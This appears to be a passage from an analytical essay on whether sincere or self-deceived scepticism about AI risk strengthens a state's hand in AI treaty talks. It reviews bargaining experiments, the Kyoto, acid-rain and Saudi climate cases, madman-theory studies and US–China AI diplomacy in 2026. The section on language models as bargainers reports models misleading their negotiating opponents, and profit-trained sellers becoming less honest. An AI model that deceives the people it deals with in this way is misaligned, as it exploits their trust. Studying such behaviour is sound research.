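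Receivers paid a good deal of attention to the messages, but they trusted flattering ones no more than messages about a random number. They seem to have allowed for the sender's interest even when the news was pleasant. By analogy, the worried side would discount reassurance from a state that profits from AI, however much it wanted to be reassured. Senders knew the true rank and receivers were guarding against plain lies, so the experiment doesn't show that sincerity is useless. The result may also depend on the details of the game. Burro and Castagnetti report that Hagenbach and Saucet, who ran a similar game, also found no extra trust in the flattering version. But in a version where senders gained from low guesses, receivers were less sceptical of messages about their own intelligence than of neutral ones. Senders in that game could be vague but not false, as in many diplomatic statements.

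Onlookers can also foresee self-persuasion. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the judges at the online tournaments to predict how far apart the two sides' answers would be. The judges predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts (it was 7.8) and 7.7 points in confidence (it was 7.2). An experienced counterpart could likewise allow for self-persuasion in an envoy whose job is to argue that AI is safe.

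Confidence also seems to impress people less as they get to know the confident person. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra describe a study by Lamba and Nityananda of 73 college students who rated themselves and one another at the beginning and end of a semester. Overconfident students received higher ratings from their peers than underconfident ones did, but the advantage shrank over the semester. A meta-analysis by Dufner and colleagues similarly found that people who think too well of themselves make a better first impression, but the benefit later fades. These studies are correlational, so they can't show that confidence caused the good impression. Still, the fading gives some reason to doubt that self-deception helps most in repeated talks between officials who know one another.

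The same review cites a study by Wright and colleagues as evidence against the theory. People who scored high on a questionnaire measuring self-deception were less credible and less confident when they lied to a group about their opinions. This suggests that a general tendency to self-deception doesn't make someone a good liar. But the participants knew they were lying, so the result leaves open whether they would have been convincing about something they had come to believe.

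### From test scores to a disputed risk

The Munich employers had good reason to treat confidence as evidence, because contestants knew how many puzzles they had failed to solve and the employers knew nothing else about their performance. A worried delegation has its own scientists and test results, and an opinion it has held for years. It should be harder to persuade, which implies a *k* well below 0.32, unless the sceptic's state has run important tests that nobody else has seen.

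The employers who listened to the contestants also risked little, since believing the wrong one only reduced their chance of winning €10. A government that wrongly accepts a low estimate of AI risk exposes its population to the danger. Higher stakes would probably make listeners check claims more carefully, and negotiations that last months give them more time to do so than the Munich interviews, which lasted a few seconds.

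Self-persuasion about AI could also be stronger or weaker than the average, because the effect varied greatly between motions at the tournaments. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average for the motion on using private military companies against terrorism. A large effect on one measure of belief also did not predict a large effect on another. Of the subjects Schwardmann and colleagues included, geoengineering is probably the closest to AI, because it is a technology with disputed and possibly global risks. But even those debaters were students who had 15 minutes to prepare and did not represent governments.

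None of these experiments compared a sincere believer with a well-rehearsed pretender making the same case. A government would need that comparison before deciding that real belief was worth having. The Munich contestants had no coaching, and their private doubts showed. The bargaining experiment on anger, which used a scripted actress, suggests that a professional might hide such doubts better.

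The experiments also concentrate on whether listeners adopt the speaker's opinion, but the commitment effect only requires a listener to conclude that the speaker will act on it. The Munich employers' ratings of each contestant's honesty and confidence come closer to measuring this, since an employer could find a contestant sincere and still doubt that they had finished in the top two. However, nobody in the interviews had an offer to accept or refuse, so employers never had to judge what a contestant would turn down.

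## Experiments on whether biased beliefs win better bargains

A negotiator can convince a listener and still get a poor deal or no deal. To test whether biased beliefs help negotiators, an experiment has to record both the terms people agree on and how often they fail to agree. Suppose a biased bargainer gets 60% of the money in every completed deal, but one negotiation in four fails and pays nothing. The bargainer's average payoff is then 45%, less than the 50% from an even split that never fails. Anyone who looked only at the completed deals would think the bias was an advantage.

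### The motorcycle lawsuit

The best-known experiments on this question use a mock lawsuit. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues used it in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) to test whether bias causes impasse, and *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rules. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. The two players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows that the other has read them. A judge has already ruled on the same file, and if the players don't settle within 30 minutes, the driver must pay the judge's award. Neither player knows that the award was $30,560.

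Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the players, and the driver started with $10. Every five minutes both submitted a figure at the same time. If the driver's offer was at least as high as the motorcyclist's demand, they settled at the midpoint. Otherwise each paid $5,000 in legal fees and they continued, up to a maximum of $25,000 in fees each.

Before negotiating, each player privately guessed the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses in this series of experiments were still, on average, almost twice as high as the drivers'.

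Like an estimate of AI risk, a player's guess determines how good the no-deal outcome looks. Going to the judge costs the pair $50,000 in fees, so when they submit their first figures, a bargaining range exists as long as the motorcyclist's guess is less than $50,000 above the driver's (assuming that neither cares about uncertainty as such). By the third attempt they have spent $20,000, so a gap of more than $30,000 leaves no range. Holding out for better terms uses up the savings that make a settlement possible.

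In the early experiments, pairs whose guesses were further apart settled less often. That doesn't prove that the guesses caused the failures, since combative people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. The 1995 experiment addressed this by varying when players learned their roles. Some learned their role before reading the file, while others read it and guessed the award first, then learned their role just before negotiating. Babcock and colleagues report that the players who learned late showed no self-serving bias and settled more effectively. Since the players' temperaments should have been similar in both groups, the difference suggests that reading the file in a biased way made settlement harder.

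This result has only partly held up. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when players knew their role first. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian comparison of the two experiments favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success, partly because the way players weighed the legal arguments fully explained the drop in settlements. The original experiment is therefore an unsafe guide to the size of the effect.

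### What happened when players listed their own weaknesses

In *Creating Convergence*, 98 business students played the same lawsuit for points towards their course grades. After reading the file, half of the pairs received a short note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case. Each player in these pairs then had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the other player never saw the list.

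Of the 26 pairs who made no list, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% (one pair) of the 23 who made one. The average gap between the two players' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. In earlier experiments, just telling players about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

The driver's payment goes to the motorcyclist, so when both players are biased, the bias affects their average payoff only through legal fees. These averaged $27,308 per pair without the lists and $13,478 with them, so thinking about the weaknesses in their own case left the average player $6,915 better off.

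One player could still have gained at the other's expense. Suppose that settlements would normally average the judge's award, and that a single biased player caused as many failures and delays as two did here. To make up for the extra fees, that player would need terms about $10,600 better than the award in the cases that settled, which is a lot on an award of $30,560. But the experiment doesn't show what a lone biased player would get, because either both players listed their weaknesses or neither did. The claim about AI risk concerns a sceptic facing a more realistic opponent, which is also the combination that Heller and Winter's model favours.

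Real and simulated labour disputes give similar results. In Thompson and Loewenstein's (1992) *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, people negotiated under the threat of a strike that would be costly for both sides. The more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer the strikes lasted. More background information made the bias worse, which is discouraging for a subject as heavily documented as AI safety, but the bias was weaker after the negotiation than before it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study that found the same bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In that study, the two sides named the districts they considered comparable to their own. Autor points out that their answers may have been strategic and that other differences between districts could have affected strikes.

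### Overconfident pairs

To create overconfidence, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, gave 190 people in Lausanne either an easy or a hard general-knowledge quiz. People tend to overrate how they did compared with others after an easy quiz, because they forget that everyone else found it easy too, and to underrate themselves after a hard one. The participants then bargained in pairs over 39 Swiss francs if their combined quiz performance was good, or 20 if it wasn't. Each pair had ten minutes to exchange any proposals they liked, and got nothing if they didn't agree.

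After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after the hard one. With only 95 pairs, this difference falls just short of statistical significance. Among overconfident pairs, only those dividing 20 francs failed to agree, and 28% of them did. All 22 overconfident pairs dividing 39 francs reached a deal, and more than half split the money evenly.

Both players in a pair had taken the same quiz, so the average share in a completed deal was necessarily half. When failed deals count as zero, overconfident players with 20 francs to divide averaged 7.20 francs each, while players who had taken the hard quiz averaged 9.50. With 39 francs, the overconfident players did slightly better, averaging 19.50 against 18.80, because one pair in the other group failed to agree. With 20 francs to divide, a lone overconfident player who caused 28% of deals to fail would need to average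 more than 13.20 francs, about two-thirds of the total, in completed deals to do better than the hard-quiz players' 9.50.

These failures had a different cause from those in the lawsuit. Everyone knew that players got nothing without a deal, so any division that gave both of them something was better. Overconfidence had changed what people thought they deserved. When asked what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, the two players in an overconfident pair claimed shares that added up to 116% on average, compared with 108% after the hard quiz.

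It isn't clear why the larger sum prevented failures. Overconfident pairs with 39 francs started further apart than pairs who had taken the hard quiz, but they then conceded more, perhaps because they had more to lose. If so, talks between sceptical states would resemble the bargaining over 20 francs, since states that think the risk is low would see little to gain from a limit.

### Choosing not to know

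Experiments on ignorance give more support to the idea that a bargainer can gain by knowing less. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested Schelling's suggestion on 592 people in Cologne. In their game, a proposer offers one of two divisions of money, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Option A always pays the proposer more than option B. A random draw, which the responder always sees, determines which option pays the responder more, with equal odds for each.

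Responders frequently rejected option A when it was bad for them and the proposer had also seen the draw, but they accepted almost every offer when the proposer could not have known the draw. Ignorant proposers therefore almost always got the option they preferred. They keep this advantage even when rejected offers are counted, because ignorance improved their terms and also made rejection rarer.

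In another version, proposers could choose whether to look at the draw, at no cost. Conrads and Irlenbusch expected responders to punish proposers who chose not to look, but responders tended to reject unfavourable offers from these proposers less often than from proposers who had looked. The effect was clearer when an attempt to look failed half the time, so that a responder couldn't tell whether a proposer had wanted to know. When responders couldn't see whether the proposer knew the draw, few proposers stayed ignorant. This suggests that many proposers had avoided the information because of how it would look to the responder.

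Ignorance seems to have worked here as an excuse. Responders put up with a bad offer when they couldn't blame the proposer for intending it, which is different from believing the proposer can't concede. The proposers lost nothing by not looking, since option A paid them more whichever way the draw went. A ministry that declines to test its own AI models, by contrast, gives up information about its own losses. The result would apply more directly to a government that avoided finding out how much a proposed limit would hurt the other country.

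*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports an experiment on ignorance as a commitment, using a different game. Two players each demand part of a sum, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. The second player could commit in advance not to see the first player's demand, and the first player knew whether the second had done so. As in DiGiovanni's example of Alice and Bob, refusing to look makes a high demand riskier for the other player.

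Conrads and Irlenbusch report that players in this experiment avoided the information more often as the rounds went on, and that the division of the money became more even. The published version, *Do people make strategic commitments?*, adds that players learned to avoid the information only after substantial time. Governments will have few chances to practise on AI treaties. A more even division also doesn't guarantee a higher average payoff, because two players who can't see each other's demands may together ask for more than there is to divide. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) reports that efficiency differed significantly between versions of the game, which theory had not predicted. The terms of completed deals therefore don't fully measure what the commitment is worth.

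Conrads and Irlenbusch also describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which responders first set the lowest offer they would accept, and proposers could look at this figure for free before making an offer. About a third of proposers didn't look and offered half, while those who looked offered exactly the minimum. Responders set higher minimums when proposers could look than when they couldn't, as Schelling's reasoning predicts.

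Ignorance can also be harmful. Conrads and Irlenbusch summarise work by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers to people who didn't know how much money was available. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* also reports more unequal outcomes when one side doesn't know the size of the sum. But in an early experiment by Siegel and Fouraker, sellers who didn't know the buyers' payoffs tended to do better than the buyers, who knew both sides' payoffs, though the difference wasn't significant. Siegel and Fouraker thought the ignorant sellers aimed higher because they couldn't form realistic expectations. These results suggest that negotiators can benefit from not knowing what the other side stands to gain, but are hurt by not knowing how much there is to divide. A state that hasn't studied AI risk may not know either.

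### Language models as bargainers

Researchers can change what a language model knows, or train it to bargain harder, and then replay the same negotiation. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bought and sold cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, set so that a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

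With all five models tested, the player who didn't know the other's limit did better than the player who knew both limits, although game theory predicts that the informed player will get most of the gain from the trade. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, for example, an uninformed buyer got 70% of the gain and an informed seller 29%. These figures count failed negotiations as zero, which made little difference because at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. The informed players conceded towards the high demands of the uninformed ones, much as Siegel and Fouraker's buyers may have done.

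The informed players also misled their opponents. Another model judged their honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading without technically lying. The uninformed players were somewhat trusting, yet the deception didn't win the informed players a better price. The five models differed in honesty but had almost the same average payoff. The similar payoffs are weak evidence on whether honesty lowers a player's payoff, because each model played against itself, so its average over both roles had to be close to half of the gain.

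In a sharper test, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as a seller, with no reward for a failed negotiation. During training, only the seller knew the other side's limit. The trained sellers became less honest and obtained much higher prices in completed deals. The table shows how their results changed from those of the untrained model, as a percentage of the gain available from the trade. Each cell gives the results of two training methods.

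| Who knew the other side's limit | Change in the seller's share of completed deals | Change in the seller's average payoff, counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +37 and +48 | +37 and +30 |
| Seller only, as in training | +35 and +47 | +31 and +18 |
| Buyer only | +33 and +43 | −6 and −4 |
| Neither | +48 and +49 | −10 and −28 |

The training appeared to help sellers in every condition when only completed deals were counted. When failed negotiations were included, sellers gained only where they knew the buyer's limit. The small losses in the third row may not mean much. But when neither side knew the other's limit, one method raised the price in completed deals by about half of the available gain, yet left the seller much worse off once failures were counted. This matters for AI talks, where each government has to guess what the other would accept.

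Toughness helped when the researchers trained the buyer instead. The buyer gained in all four conditions, including the two where it didn't know the seller's limit. In those two, it pushed the price down by 12% to 21% of the available gain, far less than the sellers had pushed it up. Moderate demands seem to have been safer than extreme ones, which fits the model by Heifetz and colleagues.

Training both sides together was worse for the pair. With one of the methods, when only the buyer knew the seller's limit, their combined payoff fell from 90% of the available gain to 83%. The seller's share of completed deals rose by about 21 points, but its average payoff rose by only 15 points, while the buyer's fell by 22.

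These results apply to human negotiators only loosely. Some trained sellers closed deals at an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers agreed to lose money. A competent delegation would refuse such deals, so an aggressive seller would fail more often. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared four language models with human bargainers and found that the models opened at the extremes of the possible range and kept to fixed targets whatever their bargaining power, while people adapted to the situation. Newer models may bargain differently. The models in *Used Car Salesbots?* had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not build or lose a reputation.

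The training changed how hard the models bargained and how honest they were, but it didn't give them a false belief about what would happen without a deal. To test the effect of such a belief, researchers could tell one seller that its alternative is better than it really is, and tell another the truth but instruct it to make the same demands. If the two did equally well, the false belief would have no advantage over the instruction.

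## Evidence from past treaty talks and from threats of irrational behaviour

Historians of treaty talks, unlike experimenters, can rarely find out what a delegation privately thought. A state that says it doubts a danger also usually has something to lose from a treaty and may be able to block it, so it might have won the same concession without the doubt. Talks on air pollution and climate change are useful precedents for AI because they also concerned a disputed harm that crossed borders.

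### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed ratification by countries that had produced at least 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* puts the United States' share at 36.1% and Russia's at 17.4%. The United States rejected the treaty in 2001, and the other industrialised countries together accounted for 46.5%, so the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

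Russia would have to do very little in return. Its limit was its 1990 level of emissions, but Soviet industry had since collapsed, and by 1999 Russia was emitting 38% less than that. It could sell the unused allowance to other countries, so it stood to gain from the treaty even if climate change was harmless. A well-informed counterpart might have expected it to ratify without concessions, but Russia won two.

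The first concerned forests. Countries could count some of the carbon their managed forests absorbed towards their targets, up to a cap. In July 2001, negotiators in Bonn set Russia's cap at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. In October, the head of Russia's weather service asked for 33 million. His letter, which appears in the UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), attributed the figure to Russian experts working from national data. (The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention.)

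At the next round of talks, in Marrakesh, the conference president proposed 25 million tonnes in a draft decision of 9 November, the UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001). The version issued a day later gave Russia the full 33 million. A footnote in each version described the new figure as the correction of an error in the Bonn text. EcoEquity's *After Marrakech* (2002), written by two campaigners, repeated a conference rumour that even Russia's own data justified only about 25 million. Over the five-year commitment period, the increase from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes a year allowed Russia to claim up to 77 million extra tonnes.

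Doubts about climate change played no visible part in this. Russia's letter was about forest data, and the country's best-known sceptic did most of his campaigning against the treaty in the following two years. Russia's veto is a better explanation, especially as other countries used the same leverage. Russia belonged to the Umbrella Group, a loose alliance that included Japan, Canada and Australia. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 October* (2001), most regional groups accepted a package deal on 8 November, but the Umbrella Group held out and the talks ran into Saturday morning. An observer from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research noted that the threat of not agreeing had proved powerful. Japan also won looser rules, although its politicians often spoke of the treaty's importance. Australia kept pressing for weaker rules even after its government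 announced during the conference that it would not ratify.

Pete Hodgson, New Zealand's climate change minister, defended the forest deal but called the science of such forest credits "quite dodgy", Fallow reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. Hodgson argued that the extra Russian credits were equivalent to less than a third of 1% of world emissions, and that experts would review Russia's figures before it could claim the credits.

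The second concession was European support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2002, Russia's prime minister announced that his country would ratify the treaty, but it did not do so until November 2004. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, interviewed 14 people in Moscow and Washington about the delay. Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's chief economic adviser, received much of the press coverage in those years. He denied that anyone had shown a link between carbon dioxide and climate change, and calculated that the treaty would hold Russia's growth to 1.25% a year. He also claimed that each 1% of economic growth brought 2% more emissions. But Douma and Ratsiborinskaya point out that Russia's economy grew by 30% between 1998 and 2003 while its emissions grew much more slowly. Yuri Izrael, the country's leading climatologist,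 also questioned whether human activity was a significant cause of climate change, but more than 250 members of the Russian Academy of Sciences signed a petition in favour of ratification.

In May 2004, the European Union agreed to support Russia's WTO membership. Putin denied that there was a formal bargain, but said the EU's concessions would help and that Russia would speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. An economist at the American group Environmental Defense told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to world levels.

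Illarionov was probably sincere, since he kept attacking the treaty after Russia had ratified it and had nothing left to gain by holding out. Izrael also kept attacking it. Putin's view is much less clear. In 2003, he joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats, but also acknowledged the danger of droughts and floods. Some observers thought he had favoured ratification all along. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that he let the critics keep talking because uncertainty about Russia's decision helped him get more from other governments. If so, sincere sceptics strengthened Russia's bargaining position, and Putin did not have to share their beliefs.

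This differs from strategic delegation because Illarionov had no power to commit Russia. In December 2003, he caused a stir by suggesting that Russia would not ratify. According to NRDC's *Kremlin Corrects Kyoto Climate Comment, Voices Support for Warming Pact* (2003), a deputy economy minister contradicted him the next day, saying that Russia was still moving towards ratification.

Russia could veto the treaty, so the EU had reason to offer something in return for its signature. But Russia stood to profit from the treaty, so the veto alone doesn't explain why the EU should have feared a refusal. An influential adviser who thought the treaty ruinous made a refusal more believable. Russia had also become less eager for reasons unrelated to climate science. After the United States withdrew, demand for Russia's spare allowance fell, and estimates of what Russia could earn from it dropped from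 between $4 billion and $35 billion a year to between $150 million and $2 billion.

The EU doesn't seem to have taken the scepticism at face value either. The Moscow Times' *Illarionov Makes His Case On Kyoto* reported that Europeans were accusing Russia of "playing poker" with the treaty. In January 2004, the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen told a committee of the German parliament that Russia apparently wanted to link ratification to easier terms for joining the WTO. Four months later, the EU agreed to support Russia's membership. The simplest interpretation is that the EU made concessions because Russia could block the treaty, and that the sceptics at most made those concessions larger. There is no sign that the sceptics persuaded the EU, since it remained the treaty's main champion throughout.

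### Britain and acid rain

Britain gave up its scepticism about acid rain in response to evidence. In the early 1980s, Norway and Sweden blamed sulphur from British power stations for acidifying their lakes and killing the fish. The British government and the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned operator of the power stations in England and Wales, replied that nobody had proved the connection and that expensive filters might achieve little. Britain refused to join the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, whose members promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

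The doubt was convenient, because Britain would have paid for the filters while much of the benefit went abroad. But the electricity board and the National Coal Board also paid about £5 million for a research programme run by the Royal Society and the Norwegian and Swedish academies of science. If the electricity board had only been feigning doubt, it would have had reason to avoid funding such research. The programme could also have been a way to buy time, since its final report was not due until 1990.

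Evidence came sooner from Scotland. In 1983, Roger Flower and Richard Battarbee of University College London published a study of algae preserved in the mud of two lochs. Their work and later studies showed that lochs had become more acidic since the nineteenth century, including some without the conifer plantations that sceptics had blamed. Walter Marshall, the electricity board's chairman, came to accept that British emissions were part of the problem, and in September 1986 the government agreed to fit filters at three large power stations. Diplomacy may have influenced the timing, as Margaret Thatcher visited Norway that month. West Germany had also been pressing the rest of the European Community to act since changing its own policy in 1982.

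Britain got easier terms than West Germany in the European Community's 1988 directive on large power stations. It had to cut sulphur emissions from existing plants by 20% by 1993 and 60% by 2003, while West Germany had to cut them by 40% and 70%. But Britain had begun to change its position on the science two years earlier, and its dependence on high-sulphur coal and the need for unanimous agreement are enough to explain the difference. Britain's doubts delayed the costs of filters for several years, but they were a weak commitment because Britain gave them up when the evidence improved.

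### Saudi Arabia in the climate talks

Saudi Arabia has changed much less. According to CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), Saudi envoys contest new climate science both in the treaty talks and in the UN's scientific panel on climate change. Rising temperatures and falling groundwater at home have done little to change this. We would expect such persistence from a self-deceived negotiator, but equally from an oil exporter that accepts the science and wants to protect its sales, so the delegates' behaviour does not show what they believe.

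*Striving for No* (Depledge, 2008) presents Saudi Arabia as an example of a country that takes part in talks without wanting them to produce an agreement. Such a party does not need better terms from the other side, because delay is already a success. Saudi envoys have nevertheless asked for money, insisting that help for countries vulnerable to climate change be linked to compensation for oil-rich countries' lost sales (*$170,000 a minute*, e-mc2.gr). They have had some success with such demands. One decision adopted at Marrakesh in 2001 gave priority to helping developing countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels diversify their economies.

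Saudi Arabia's greatest success has been keeping things out of agreements. At the 2025 climate summit in Belém, Brazil, more than half the countries present wanted the final agreement to mention phasing out fossil fuels. ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia actively undermines Cop30 deal* (2025) reports that the Saudi delegate threatened to collapse the consensus if the text targeted the country's oil industry. The final text did not mention a phase-out. Countries have never agreed on a voting rule for these summits, so a determined objector can block a decision whether or not anyone finds its view of the science convincing. Other oil producers also opposed the wording, which makes it even harder to attribute the result to Saudi beliefs.

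### Leaders with a reputation for madness

People are more likely to remember a sceptical state that won a concession than one whose partners ignored it or gave up, so famous cases probably make scepticism look more useful than it is. Three cases would also be too few to separate the effect of a belief from that of a veto, even with full access to government archives. Studies of the madman strategy, which test whether leaders who seem irrational get their way more often, can deal with part of this problem by counting failures as well as successes.

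Richard Nixon called the strategy the "madman theory". He told an aide that he wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. A research review published by Tufts University reports that his attempts won no concessions. Because Nixon was pretending, his failure shows only that one leader's act did not work, and does not show what a leader who really was irrational would have achieved.

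The type of madness also matters. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus (2019) distinguishes leaders who seem not to weigh consequences from those who calculate sensibly but have extreme preferences. McManus also asks whether the trait is general or confined to one issue, and argues that extreme preferences on a single issue help most. Hitler's opponents initially saw him this way in 1938, when he demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and Britain and France gave in. If a leader seems extreme about only one thing, giving way on it might settle the dispute. A sincere AI sceptic would fit this type best, because they reason normally from an unusual estimate of one danger. McManus cautions that other factors also influenced the outcomes of the cases studied.

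*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020), a larger statistical study, covers disputes from the mid-1980s to 2010 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. It measures a leader's reputation for madness by counting words that suggest madness in news reports from the year before. The corrected results use 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders to test whether such a reputation deters challenges, and 759 disputes to test whether it makes the other side back down.

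Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were much more likely to be challenged. For a pair of countries with the average 0.7% yearly chance of a dispute, the estimate implies a rise to about 6%. A slight reputation for madness also increased the risk, but by much less.

In the disputes, a strong reputation for madness made the other side more likely to respond with force. Targets did so in 42% of all disputes, rising to an estimated 59% when the challenger had such a reputation. A slight reputation made no clear difference on average, but it made a forceful response less likely when the challenger had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. A strong reputation did more harm the more powerful the challenger was. If the same pattern held in AI talks, a weaker state might gain a little from seeming somewhat unreasonable, while a leading AI power would be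 more likely to provoke resistance.

The result for strong reputations rests on only about 14 of the 759 disputes. It almost disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. It also loses statistical significance in the 491 disputes where the challenger wanted to change the existing situation, which are the closest to a negotiation over new terms. The finding that a mad reputation invites challenges is more secure because it holds in nearly all the alternative tests.

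McManus's explanation is that people who seem mad cannot convincingly promise to keep the peace. An opponent that expects a concession to bring more demands has less reason to concede. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, CEIBS's summary of a later talk by McManus, adds that a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but promises less so. In AI talks, a state that sees little danger could have a similar problem, because it has less reason to keep to a limit. The problem would be milder because the state still responds to rewards and penalties.

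Survey experiments have produced more favourable evidence for the strategy. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five, which found that perceived madness gives a leader a limited advantage against foreign opponents but reduces the leader's support at home. This loss can cancel the advantage if foreign governments conclude that the leader will soon have to back down. Survey respondents judge imaginary crises, so their answers are better evidence about how people reason than about what governments would concede.

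The American tariffs of 2025 showed both effects. Donald Trump had already used the strategy in trade talks with South Korea in 2017, when he reportedly told his negotiator to warn the Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". According to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel responded to the 2025 tariffs by offering to lower trade barriers, and Britain made limited concessions. But as the public and businesses grew alarmed, Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before completing a single deal. The United States later cut its tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without first getting any specific, substantial concession. A president who sincerely believed that tariffs did no harm might have held out longer, but voters would still have faced the higher prices.

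## Evidence from AI diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

Governments first discussed catastrophic AI risk at a summit in November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the danger together but accepted no limit on what anyone could build, so they gave up very little by admitting the danger.

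### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 other countries supported. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Since the two governments had almost opposite complaints, a refusal to sign is poor evidence of what a government thinks about the risk.

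American officials differed in how they spoke about AI at the United Nations that September. Trump told the General Assembly that AI could be dangerous as well as enormously useful, and proposed using it to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Kratsios also listed existential risk among the ideological fixations that he said hold back progress. This is about as close as a senior American official has come to professing that the risk is low.

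The United States did endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and Britain. The declaration focused on spreading access to AI and relied on voluntary cooperation.

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the focus of the summits moved from safety towards opportunity, which suited a government that wanted no limits. France had chosen its broader theme in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and India had its own reasons to care about access, so American scepticism alone doesn't explain the shift.

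### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held one such meeting with China, in Geneva in 2024. The first under Trump took place in September 2026 as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

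During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), covered both agreements in a few lines. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

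In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. China's public summary mentioned neither item. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still had not announced a date for the next round. They also had not said who would staff the incident channel, what would justify an alert or what should happen after one.

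Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides gave different accounts of the result. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and called this a major achievement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese readout, which appears in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for human control of the technology, but the readout does not mention a military agreement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow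 strong regulation of AI.

Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese readout mentions a separate November session of the AI dialogue. The firm results of 2026 are therefore a forum for talks and a plan for an alert channel.

### Whether the sceptical side received anything for joining

The September summit also produced trade terms the United States wanted. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two governments also extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods. Because the first AI session was part of the trade talks, officials could easily have linked the two subjects.

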